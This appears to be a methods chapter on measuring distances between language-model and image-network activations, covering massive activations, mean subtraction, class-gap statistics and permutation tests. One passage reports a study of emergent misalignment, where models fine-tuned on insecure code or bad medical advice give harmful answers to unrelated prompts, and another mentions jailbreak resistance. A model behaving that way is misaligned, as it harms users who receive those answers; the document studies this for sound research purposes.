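Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, they calculated how much each of the 768 units contributed to the average cosine similarity. In the tenth and eleventh layers of XLNet, a single unit accounted for at least 99% of that average. In XLNet's final layer, the top unit had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosine and correlation distance are nearly equal when almost all units are near zero, so the result applies to both.

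Timkey and van Schijndel then removed the top units and checked whether the same pairs were still similar. After they removed one unit from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. In the final layer of GPT-2, the figure was 82% after they removed one unit and 23% after they removed three. A matrix computed from all the units of such a layer therefore describes only a few of them. The dominant units often tracked full stops and the first position in the text. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2, so the units that determined the distances were not the ones that mattered most for the output.

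Larger models have a more extreme version of this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557, while the median was near 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two of that model's units, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the starting token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

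This makes averaging over tokens risky. If a LLaMA2-7B prompt has 20 tokens and the average includes the starting token, that token alone contributes about 128 to one unit of the average. With 40 tokens, it contributes about 64. Any two prompts would then look almost identical by correlation distance, and short prompts would lie far from long ones by Euclidean distance, regardless of content. Using the last token is safer, unless it is the prompt's first full stop, as it can be in a one-sentence prompt.

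More recent models still have massive activations, but papers disagree about where they occur. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In the random five-token sequence they show for LLaMA-3.2-1B, an early block produced massive activations only at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the vector at such a token keeps nearly the same direction and length for different inputs. The distance between any two items measured there would be close to zero. But Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report massive activations at every token in Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia, with magnitudes that grow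 with model size. For Pythia, however, they averaged the three largest activations over all tokens, which can't show whether every token contributes. A researcher using one of these models should therefore check the largest units in the vectors being analysed.

The network may still need such a unit even if the distance leaves it out. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values instead changed almost nothing. The network needs these activations, but they hardly vary from input to input, so they can't be used to tell items apart.

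Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the resulting similarities matched human judgements of word pairs. Standardising each unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a large sample of text, worked best. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most layers but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units also varied a lot. Replacing activations with their ranks within each vector, which turns the Pearson correlation into a Spearman correlation, improved the match in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising did. In the example of 4,096 units, ranking would put the value of 100 just one place above the next unit, and the distance would rise from 0.29 to 0.999.

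The remedies can also change how well a layer appears to match human similarity judgements. Earlier work had found that the last layers of such models matched them poorly, but after standardising, Timkey and van Schijndel found that the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. A drawback of standardising is that a unit that barely responds to anything counts as much as one that responds strongly.

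### Subtracting each unit's mean over the items

"Centring" can refer to two different operations. In a table with one row per item and one column per unit, correlation distance subtracts each row's mean from that row, which uses only that item's data. Some researchers also subtract each column's mean before computing any distance, as Haxby and colleagues did with their voxels. The correlation distance between two items then depends on all the other items in the study.

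The cat and dog from the six-item example have a correlation distance of 0.2. If the researcher first subtracts each unit's mean over the three animals and three vehicles, the distance becomes 0.32. If the study contains only the three animals, the same subtraction makes it 1.40, even though the original activations of the cat and dog are unchanged. This happens because the shared animal pattern is now part of the mean, so subtracting it leaves only the differences between the animals.

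When two classes are the same size, the overall mean lies halfway between their centroids, so subtracting it makes one centroid exactly the negative of the other. In the six-item example, the mean between-class distance rises from 1.11 to 1.80 and the within-class distance from 0.18 to 0.29, so the class gap grows from 0.93 to 1.51. All nine correlations between an animal and a vehicle are negative after the subtraction. Because the subtraction itself pushes the classes towards opposite patterns, these correlations are not evidence that the network represents vehicles as the opposite of animals.

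Unequal class sizes can also distort the comparison by making the smaller class look more uniform, even when both classes are equally spread out. Suppose that in a layer with many units, the squared distance between the class centroids equals the typical squared distance of a prompt from its own class centroid. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, both classes have a within-class distance of 0.8 after mean subtraction. With 90 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones, the overall mean lies close to the harmless centroid. Subtracting it leaves the harmful prompts with a strong common pattern and the harmless ones with almost none, so the within-class distance is about 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.99 for harmless ones.

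Ramírez, Revsine and Merriam (2020), in *What do across-subject analyses really tell us about neural coding?*, encountered the problem in simulations of randomly connected two-layer networks. They gave the networks images with a known correlation structure and varied the overall strength of the images. They report that "deceptively complex representational structures" emerged from arbitrary choices such as whether to subtract the mean. For example, suppose four items differ only in strength, so their vectors point in the same direction but have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation distances between them are zero. Subtracting their mean, which has length 2.5, leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the common pattern. The two weaker items are then at the maximum correlation distance of 2 from the two stronger ones.

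Subtracting the mean, or any other baseline, from every item leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. A researcher who needs mean subtraction for correlation distance, for example to remove the effect of a unit with a large constant activation, can take the means from a fixed reference collection instead of the items under study, as Timkey and van Schijndel did with a large text sample. The distances then don't change when the researcher adds or removes an item, but they still depend on the reference collection, so the paper should name it.

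### When length changes the conclusion

Correlation and cosine distance treat a weak response and a strong one as identical if their patterns match. They can also place two weak responses far apart. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near 0, and so a distance near 1, even though both are close to zero and nothing distinguishes the items they represent. The Euclidean distance between them would be small.

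The choice reversed a result in one of the twelve settings that Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code. Li and colleagues tested whether distances in the original model could predict it. They recorded activations at the last token of 822 prompts and measured each prompt's cosine distance from the centroid of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get answers with higher ratings, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and rating. This probably overstates the relationship, because it comes from the best layer in each setting and from averages over groups of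 up to 20 prompts.

For Gemma-3-27B fine-tuned on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave the opposite sign, with more harmful answers to prompts farther from the fine-tuning data. The activation vectors varied widely in length, averaging about 62,000, but pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance therefore measured little except length (rank correlation 0.99). Because longer vectors were associated with more harmful answers (correlation 0.75), Euclidean distance was too.

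The squared Euclidean distance between a prompt *x* and a centroid *c* has one part that depends on the difference in length and another that depends on the angle θ between them:

‖*x* − *c*‖² = (‖*x*‖ − ‖*c*‖)² + 2‖*x*‖‖*c*‖(1 − cos θ)

If a vector and the centroid both have length 62,000, cosine similarities from 0.99 down to 0.95 correspond to Euclidean distances from about 8,800 to 19,600. A vector pointing in the same direction as the centroid but 50% longer would be 31,000 away. A moderate difference in length can therefore affect the distance more than any difference in direction within this range.

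The same model fine-tuned on bad medical advice showed no reversal. Longer vectors again went with more harmful answers, but they were closer to the centroid by Euclidean distance, with a correlation of −0.89. The formula suggests a reason, which Li and colleagues do not test. Lengthening a prompt's vector moves it away from the centroid if the vector is already longer than the centroid, and towards the centroid if it is shorter.

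Li and colleagues trust the cosine result and say that it recovers the "semantic direction". Its agreement with the other eleven settings supports their view. But length was also a good predictor of harmful answers in this model, for reasons they don't explain, so cosine distance discarded useful information along with the nuisance variation.

The architecture of current language models gives some reason to prefer cosine distance. Mao and colleagues describe how each attention or feed-forward step in LLaMA models first divides the incoming vector by its root mean square, so doubling the vector's length has almost no effect on the result. Cosine distance is a closer match than correlation distance because the step doesn't subtract the mean across units. Length still matters later, because each step adds its output to the original vector, and the same output changes the direction of a long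 vector less than that of a short one.

### Choosing a distance for the question

| Question | Suitable distance | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Do the classes differ in their pattern across units, regardless of strength? | Correlation or cosine | Dominant units, very weak responses, mean subtraction |
| Do they differ in any way, including strength? | Euclidean | Vector lengths in each class, units with very high variance |
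| Do they differ relative to the variation within classes? | Mahalanobis | Number of items compared with number of units |
| Do they differ when activations vary from run to run? | Cross-validated squared Euclidean or Mahalanobis | Independence of the repeated measurements |

For a single forward pass through a language model, cosine or correlation distance is a reasonable default, provided that the researcher has checked for dominant units, for example by recomputing the class gap without the five largest. If the gap disappears, the claim should be about those units, not the layer.

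A paper should also report a second distance that keeps what the main one discards. For correlation distance, Euclidean distance is the natural choice because it keeps mean level and length and is unaffected by mean subtraction. The two class gaps are on different scales, so researchers should compare their signs and check whether the same pairs of items are close under both distances. If the two distances disagree, the average vector length in each class will often explain why, as it did for Gemma-3-27B. Researchers should choose the main distance before seeing the results, since picking the largest of several gaps exaggerates the effect, just as picking the best layer does.

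## Computing the within-class and between-class averages

The within-class and between-class averages depend on which cells of the matrix the researcher includes and how much weight each class gets. The next example has six items in two classes, A and B, whose correlation distances separate the classes less clearly than those of the animals and vehicles.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
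| A1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| A3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| B1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |

### The procedure

The researcher averages the distances within each class separately, counting every pair of different items once. The three distances within class A average 0.25 and the three within class B average 0.35, so the mean within-class distance is 0.30. The nine distances between an A item and a B item average 0.50, so the class gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

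With more than two classes, the researcher computes a between-class mean for each pair of classes and then averages those means, so that large classes don't count more than small ones. Each pair also has its own gap, and the overall gap is the average of these gaps. An overall gap of 0.20 among three classes could come from pairwise gaps of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30, in which case two of the classes nearly coincide. A paper on several classes should therefore report the pairwise gaps too.

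The same subtraction has other names in neuroscience. Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, call it the category discriminability index. *Mnemonic But Not Contextual Feedback Signals Defy Dedifferentiation*, which compares the visual cortex of older and younger adults, calls it the differentiation index. In that paper, the within-class distances are between trials that show the same object.

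### What the gap measures

For correlation distance, the class gap has a simple geometric meaning. The derivation again centres each vector and scales it to length one, so that the dot product of two vectors is their correlation. Let *μ*<sub>A</sub> and *μ*<sub>B</sub> be the averages of these rescaled vectors over the two full classes from which the researcher draws the items.

An A item and a B item have an expected dot product of *μ*<sub>A</sub>·*μ*<sub>B</sub>, so their expected distance is 1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub>·*μ*<sub>B</sub>. Two different items drawn independently from class A have an expected dot product of *μ*<sub>A</sub>·*μ*<sub>A</sub>, which is the squared length ‖*μ*<sub>A</sub>‖². Their expected distance is 1 − ‖*μ*<sub>A</sub>‖², and the same holds for class B. With equally weighted classes, the expected gap is

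(1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub>·*μ*<sub>B</sub>) − ½(1 − ‖*μ*<sub>A</sub>‖²) − ½(1 − ‖*μ*<sub>B</sub>‖²) = ½‖*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>‖²

The class gap thus estimates half the squared distance between the two centroids. In the example, this is 0.20, so the centroids are about 0.63 apart. The same algebra works for cosine distance without the centring. For squared Euclidean distance, the expected gap is the full squared distance between the centroids of the original vectors. Ordinary Euclidean distance has no such formula because the square root prevents the terms from cancelling.

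The gap depends only on the two class centroids, so it does not reflect how items are arranged within each class. For example, one class might consist of two equal, tight clumps, with distances of 0 within each clump and 1 between them. In another class, every two items might be 0.5 apart. With many items, both classes have a within-class mean of about 0.5. If their centroids also coincide, swapping one class for the other leaves the gap unchanged, even though only the first class contains two distinct groups.

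The formula also saves computation, because a researcher can get the same averages from the centroids *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> of the sampled vectors instead of comparing every pair, of which there are about 50 million for 10,000 items. The mean between-class distance equals 1 − *m*<sub>A</sub>·*m*<sub>B</sub>, and the mean distance within a class of *n* items is *n*/(*n* − 1) × (1 − ‖*m*‖²). Computing the gap from both the pairs and the centroids on a small sample is a quick check of the code.

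The gap does depend on how spread out the classes are. All the rescaled vectors have length one, so the centroid of a class is long if its members point in similar directions and short if they point in many different ones. Its length is the square root of one minus the within-class distance, or about 0.87 for class A and 0.81 for class B. Two centroids can therefore lie apart because they point in different directions or because one class is looser than the other. A reader can distinguish these cases with three published means, the two within-class means *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> and the between-class mean *B*:

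cos θ = (1 − *B*) / √[(1 − *W*<sub>A</sub>)(1 − *W*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here θ is the angle between the centroids. In the example, its cosine is 0.5/0.698, or 0.72, so θ is about 44 degrees. The formula applies to correlation and cosine distance. In small samples the estimated cosine can exceed 1, which suggests that the directions don't measurably differ.

### Counting an item's distance to itself

People often compute the within-class average by selecting every cell of the matrix whose row and column have the same label. This includes the diagonal, where each item's distance to itself is zero. In the example, three of the nine cells for each class are zeros. Including them lowers the within-class means from 0.25 to 0.17 and from 0.35 to 0.23, and raises the class gap from 0.20 to 0.30.

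The larger figure is exactly half the squared distance between the centroids of the six sampled items. Sampling error tends to push these centroids farther apart than the centroids of the full classes, and including the diagonal leaves that error in the gap.

A squared distance is never negative, so a gap that includes the diagonal can't be negative, whatever the labels. The six items can be divided into two groups of three in nine other ways. The gaps for these groupings are all between −0.03 and −0.02 without the diagonal, but including it raises them to 0.12 or 0.13, even though the groupings mix the classes.

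Including the diagonal multiplies the within-class mean by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which lowers it by 10% for classes of 10 items and by 1% for classes of 100. This makes small classes look tighter than large ones. If two classes of 10 and 100 items both have a true within-class mean of 0.50, the code returns 0.45 for the small class and 0.495 for the large one. If a paper made this mistake, a reader can correct it by multiplying each within-class mean by *n*/(*n* − 1). One sign of the error is a gap that stays clearly above zero, on average, after the researcher shuffles the labels. With two classes of equal size, a permutation test won't reveal the error, because the *p*-value is the same with or without the diagonal.

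In brain imaging, the diagonal can be informative because two measurements of the response to the same stimulus differ. Ritchie, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis*, recommend estimating the diagonal from repeated measurements, because researchers otherwise can't measure how reliable the matrix is as a whole. But they say researchers must leave it out when comparing two matrices. In their simulation, including the diagonal produced convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. They suspect the same mistake affected a study by Coggan and colleagues of how far simple image properties explain category responses in visual cortex.

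Including the diagonal zeros can greatly inflate the correlation between two distance matrices. For example, if two matrices for the same six items have uncorrelated off-diagonal distances, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each matrix, the six zeros on the diagonal raise the correlation from 0 to 0.81.

In a network with fixed weights, the diagonal is always zero. Nili and colleagues point out that a related brain measure, the exemplar discriminability index, is always positive without noise. The index subtracts the average distance between repetitions of the same stimulus from the average distance between different stimuli, and without noise the repetitions are identical while the stimuli are not. A class gap that includes the diagonal has the same problem to a lesser degree, since part of it reflects only the network's different responses to different items.

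### A tight class beside a loose one

Papers often report a single within-class mean across all classes, which can hide a large difference in spread between them. Suppose harmless prompts have a within-class mean of 0.2 in some layer, harmful prompts have a mean of 0.6, and the two centroids point in the same direction. The centroids have lengths of √0.8 and √0.4, and their dot product is 0.566, so the between-class mean is 0.434.

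The two within-class means average 0.40, which gives a class gap of 0.034. The gap is positive only because the harmful prompts are more scattered and so have a shorter centroid. They don't form a group in any ordinary sense, because a harmful prompt is on average 0.6 from other harmful prompts but only 0.434 from harmless ones. Readers can't discover this from 0.40 and 0.434 alone, but with both within-class means they can compare 0.6 with 0.434, or use the formula above to find that the angle between the centroids is zero.

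Class sizes can even change the sign of the result. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 10 items form 45 pairs and 40 items form 780. Pooling all within-class pairs into one average therefore gives the 40-item class about 17 times the weight of the 10-item class.

| Harmless prompts (mean 0.2) | Harmful prompts (mean 0.6) | Within-class mean | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
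| any number | any number | 0.400, classes weighted equally | +0.034 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.578, pairs pooled | −0.144 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.222, pairs pooled | +0.212 |

The network and the between-class mean of 0.434 are the same in every row. A paper that pools its pairs could therefore report either a strong class structure or its opposite, depending on how many prompts of each kind it included. Using classes of equal size prevents this reversal, as does giving each class equal weight, which works for classes of any size.

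Nili and colleagues make a similar point about brain responses, using two conditions with the same mean pattern but variances of 0 and 1. The typical Euclidean distance is 1 between the conditions, 0 within the first and √2 within the second. Subtracting the average within-condition distance, 0.71, from 1 leaves a gap of 0.29, although the mean patterns are identical. They warn that if an unbalanced design, such as one with different numbers of stimuli per category, makes the variances differ, this effect alone can make category comparisons significant.

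Their remedy is a cross-validated distance, which depends only on the difference between the means. A simpler remedy for network activations is to use squared Euclidean distance, weight the classes equally and leave out the diagonal. A difference in variance then doesn't affect the class gap. In their example, the squared distances are 1 between the conditions and 0 and 2 within them, so the between-class and within-class averages are both 1 and the gap is zero. Correlation distance doesn't have this advantage, even though it is also a squared distance, because rescaling each vector turns a difference in spread into a difference in centroid length.

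A difference in spread can still be a finding. Harmful prompts might vary more than harmless ones because they cover more topics, or because the network responds to them less uniformly. But readers need the separate within-class means to tell a difference in spread from a difference in location.

### Normalised summaries

A gap of 0.20 can arise from means of 0.50 and 0.30 or from means of 1.00 and 0.80. Several summaries therefore relate the gap to the size of the distances. The table gives their values for the six items and for the tight and loose classes, assuming that the two classes have the same large number of items.

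| Summary | Six items | Tight and loose classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class gap | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Ratio of between-class to within-class mean | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| Average silhouette score | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Class separation index | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The ratio cancels any factor that multiplies all the distances, such as the compression that one large constant unit causes. But the ratio becomes unstable when the distances are tiny. Means of 0.02 and 0.01 have a ratio of 2, which looks stronger than a ratio of 1.67 even though the means differ by only 0.01. Papers should therefore print both means beside the ratio.

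Each item has its own silhouette score. If *a* is the item's average distance to the other members of its class and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other class, the score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the item is closer, on average, to another class than to its own. Item A1 has *a* = 0.225 and *b* = 0.46, so its score is 0.51. All six scores are positive, averaging 0.50 in class A and 0.30 in class B.

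Items in the tight class have silhouette scores of about 0.54 and items in the loose class about −0.28, which shows a problem that can't be seen in the class gap. Averaging over all the items loses this advantage, and the result depends on the class sizes. The average is −0.11 with 10 tight and 40 loose items, and 0.38 with 40 tight and 10 loose items. The average silhouette score should therefore also give each class equal weight.

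Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, designed the generalised discrimination value to compare layers of different widths. They standardise each unit over all the items, halve the result and compute Euclidean distances. They then subtract the average between-class distance from the average within-class distance and divide by the square root of the number of units. They weight classes equally in the within-class average and pairs of classes equally in the between-class average, and they exclude each item's distance to itself. Because the subtraction is the reverse of the one used for the class gap, better separation gives a more negative value. The measure can't be computed from an RDM alone, since standardising requires the activations.

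Shuffled labels give a value near 0, and Schilling and colleagues describe −1 as perfect class separability. However, classes can have almost no overlap at values well above −1. In one of the paper's examples, two round clusters in a plane have centres seven standard deviations apart and hardly overlap, yet the value is −0.72. Two equally large classes reach −1 only if each collapses to a single point. With ten equally large classes, even complete collapse gives only −0.75, because standardising fixes the total variance and the average distance between classes can't rise as far as it can with two. Comparisons between studies with different numbers of classes therefore need care, although Schilling and colleagues present the measure as independent of that number.

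Giving every unit equal weight also moves the value closer to zero when only some units separate the classes. In a layer of 100 units where 10 separate the classes perfectly and 90 vary independently of class, the value is only about −0.07. This is weaker than the −0.14 that Schilling and colleagues reported for heavily overlapping clusters with centres 1.4 standard deviations apart.

The measure is more informative within one kind of network and one set of items. Schilling and colleagues trained 15-layer networks to recognise images and measured the value at each layer. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it improved from the start and levelled off at about −0.4. For the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, it did not improve over the first five layers, sometimes got worse, and ended at about −0.1. A network with a small class gap in an early layer may therefore still separate the classes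 later. They also trained a network on the digits without labels, and the digit classes still became more separate over about 30 layers, so separation by class does not prove that a network learned from class labels.

The remaining summary in the table, the class separation index, comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*. It is one minus the mean within-class cosine distance divided by the mean distance over all pairs, with every class weighted equally:

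*R*² = 1 − *d*<sub>within</sub> / *d*<sub>total</sub>

Both averages include each item's distance to itself. The index therefore equals the share of the rescaled vectors' variance that lies between the class centroids, and it stays between 0 and 1. In the six-item example, the within-class mean is 0.20 and the mean of the whole matrix is 0.35, so the index is 0.43. Including the self-distances also causes the bias described earlier, so the nine groupings that mix the classes score 0.17 or 0.18 instead of zero. The bias is negligible for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes and usually more than a thousand training images in each.

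The index also depends on the number of classes. If the within-class mean is 0.2 and the between-class mean is 0.5, the index is 0.43 for two classes and 0.60 for a thousand, because with a thousand classes nearly all pairs are between-class. A value for two classes, such as harmful and harmless prompts, therefore isn't comparable with one for ImageNet's thousand classes.

Kornblith and colleagues show that their ratio can be calculated from several ratios in other papers, which divide within-class variance by the variance of the class centroids, or the reverse. Centroid variance is different from mean between-class distance, though the two are often confused. For the six items, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance is 1.67, while the ratio of centroid variance to within-class variance is 0.75, and a paper might call either one the between-to-within ratio.

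### Class separation and transfer to other tasks

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether a high value on any of these scales indicates a better representation. They trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors during training, using eight networks for each. They measured the class separation index in the last layer before the output.

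The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest separation and, by a small margin, the lowest accuracy on ImageNet. To test how useful the activations were for other tasks, Kornblith and colleagues kept the networks fixed and trained linear classifiers on this layer to recognise the classes of eight other image collections, including foods, birds and car models. The standard loss did best on most of these. The table shows three of the nine losses.

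| Loss | Class separation index | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% |

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other collections was −0.93. The choice of distance mattered little here, since cosine distance, cosine distance after mean subtraction and Euclidean distance all put the losses in the same order.

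Because the nine losses differ in many ways besides the separation they produce, Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single parameter, the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased the index from 0.236 to 0.770. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, but had already levelled off at a temperature of 0.04. Accuracy on car models fell from 62.9% to 25.7% and was still falling at the highest temperatures. This makes it more likely that separation itself, or something closely tied to it, makes the representations less useful for other tasks.

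Their explanation is that the losses with high separation remove differences among members of the same class. A network that gives nearly the same activations for every sports car separates sports cars well from other classes, but leaves little information for a later classifier that has to identify the car's model. The exception among the eight collections, photographs of cat and dog breeds, supports this explanation. Networks with slightly higher separation did slightly better on it, and 25 of its 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Similarly, when Kornblith and colleagues trained new classifiers to recognise the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, the networks with greater separation did better.

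The losses mainly changed the last few layers, and when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new task, average accuracy differed by little more than one percentage point. All the networks were moderately sized image classifiers trained with labels, so the size of the effect in a language model is unknown. But the mechanism doesn't depend on images, so a researcher who selects the layer with the largest normalised separation between harmful and harmless prompts may select one where the differences between kinds of harm have largely disappeared.

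For a task that uses the same classes, greater separation may be what a developer wants. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the separation of safe and harmful prompts inside language models after safety training. They report that this separation is a statistically significant indicator of how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. This doesn't conflict with the ImageNet result, because resisting jailbreaks depends on distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones.

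## Reporting the spread and testing the difference

Papers often report an average distance followed by a second number, such as 0.30 ± 0.07. If the second number is the standard deviation, which describes how far individual distances typically lie from the mean, the within-class distances of the six items in classes A and B are 0.30 ± 0.07 and the between-class distances are 0.50 ± 0.05. But authors also use ± for several other quantities, and how convincing the class gap of 0.20 is depends heavily on which one they mean.

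### What the ± can mean

| The ± shows the standard deviation over | What it describes | Effect of adding items |
|---|---|---|
| pairs of items | how much individual distances vary | stays about the same |
| pairs of items, divided by the square root of their number | the standard error of the mean, if the pairs were independent | shrinks too fast |
| resampled sets of items | how much the mean would change with other items from the same classes | shrinks with the square root of the number of items |
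| networks trained from different random starting weights | how much the mean differs between such networks | levels off |
| layers | how much the layers differ | stays about the same |

A standard error estimates how much a mean would vary if the researcher repeated the study. It doesn't measure how much the within-class and between-class distances overlap. To judge that, a reader needs the standard deviation over pairs. If the within-class and between-class distances were roughly normal, with means of 0.30 and 0.50 and standard deviations of 0.20 each, a random within-class distance would exceed a random between-class distance about 24% of the time. Adding items would make the two means more precise without reducing the overlap.

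Researchers can also count the overlap directly. *Eliminating accidental deviations to minimize generalization error and maximize replicability* (Bridgeford, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents such a count, designed for repeated measurements of the same item, and it works equally well for members of the same class. For each item, the researcher counts how often a member of the other class lies closer to it than a member of its own class. The score is one minus the share of comparisons in which this happens. It is 1 for the six items because every between-class distance is at least as large as every within-class distance.

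The meaning of ± can change even within a paper. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the error bars are standard errors in one figure and standard deviations across simulations in another, as the captions explain. Without a caption, readers can sometimes infer the meaning from the size of the number after the ±. A result of 0.300 ± 0.001 from 100 items is almost certainly a standard error over pairs, because the individual distances are very unlikely to vary so little.

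### Why pairs are not independent

The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, assumes that the observations are independent. Distances in an RDM are not independent, because one unusual item can raise every distance that involves it. In a class of 100 items, that is 99 of the 4,950 within-class distances.

The six-item matrix shows the same dependence. Item A2 is 0.04 farther than A1 from every B item, and A3 is another 0.04 farther. All nine between-class distances follow from what each of the six items contributes, so they are not nine separate pieces of evidence about the classes.

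Suppose that each distance in the class of 100 is a constant plus a contribution from each of its two items, and that the distances have a standard deviation of 0.07. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.07/√4,950, or 0.001. But the mean depends on only 100 contributions, so its true standard error is 0.01, ten times as large. Real matrices lie somewhere between this extreme and the case where every distance varies independently, in which the usual formula is correct.

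Statistical tests on pairs have the same problem. Welch's *t*-test compares two means without assuming that both groups have the same variance. Applied to the 6 within-class and 9 between-class distances, it gives *t* = 6.0 and *p* = 0.0003. But there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three, so a *p*-value below 0.10 isn't justified, as with the animals and vehicles. This is true even though every between-class distance exceeds every within-class one.

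The smallest *p*-values from the *t*-test are the least reliable. Suppose two large classes do not differ, and a single normally distributed unit determines the squared Euclidean distances in a layer. The test then gives *p* < 0.05 in about 3% of studies, slightly below the expected 5%, because an unusual item raises its distances to both classes and these increases largely cancel in the gap. But about three studies in 10,000 give a *t* of 6 or more, when the probability according to the test is two in a billion.

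### The label permutation test

A label permutation test treats items, not pairs, as the units of evidence:

1. Compute the class gap from the true labels.
2. Reassign the labels to the items at random, keeping the class sizes and leaving the distances alone.
3. Compute the gap again in exactly the same way, with the same weights and exclusions.
4. Repeat the last two steps *T* times, and count the number *t* of random gaps that are at least as large as the true one.
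5. Report *p* = (*t* + 1)/(*T* + 1).

The last formula comes from PRIMER-e's *ANOSIM for the one-way layout*, part of the manual for a statistics program that ecologists use. The true labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements, so *p* is never zero. With 9,999 relabellings, its smallest possible value is 0.0001.

More relabellings can't compensate for too few items. PRIMER-e's *Example* points out that two classes of four items have 35 distinct splits. With so few splits, *p* can't fall below about 0.03. Five items per class give 126 splits and six give 462, which lower the limit to 0.008 and 0.002. With ten items per class, there are 92,378 splits and the limit no longer matters in practice.

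A common mistake is to shuffle the distances instead of the labels. The 15 distances in the example can be split into groups of 6 and 9 in 5,005 ways, and the observed split has the largest gap. This test therefore gives *p* = 0.0002, close to the *t*-test's result, because both ignore that distances share items. A reader who sees *p* = 0.001 with three items per class can be certain that the analysis contains this mistake or a similar one.

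The relabelling must also fit the study design. If each class contains five requests in four wordings each, all four wordings of a request must get the same label. This leaves only 126 distinct splits, the same as for ten single prompts. In a matched-pair design, the researcher swaps labels only within pairs. Ten pairs allow 512 distinct splits, but five pairs allow only 16, so a study with five pairs can't reach *p* = 0.05. For such designs, the documentation for *anosim*, a function in the R ecology package vegan, describes an option that restricts shuffling to within groups of observations.

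### ANOSIM

Ecologists have long had an established test of this kind, analysis of similarities (ANOSIM). Their items are samples of the animals or plants at a site, and they want to know whether samples from the same site resemble each other more than samples from different sites. ANOSIM replaces each distance with its rank, giving the smallest distance rank 1, and computes

*R* = (*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>W</sub>) / (*M*/2)

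where *r*<sub>B</sub> and *r*<sub>W</sub> are the mean ranks of the between-class and within-class distances, and *M* is the number of distances. A label permutation test then supplies the *p*-value.

In the six-item example, the within-class distances have ranks 1 to 6, with a mean of 3.5, and the between-class distances have ranks 7 to 15, with a mean of 11. *R* is therefore (11 − 3.5)/7.5 = 1, its highest possible value, which it reaches only if every within-class distance is smaller than every between-class distance. *R* is near 0 when the labels have no relation to the distances. The nine other splits give values between −0.20 and −0.02.

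*R* is computed from ranks, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the distances, and two layers with very different ranges are easier to compare. Ranking also discards the size of the gap. The class gap is 0.93 for the animals and vehicles and 0.20 for the items of classes A and B, yet *R* is 1 for both.

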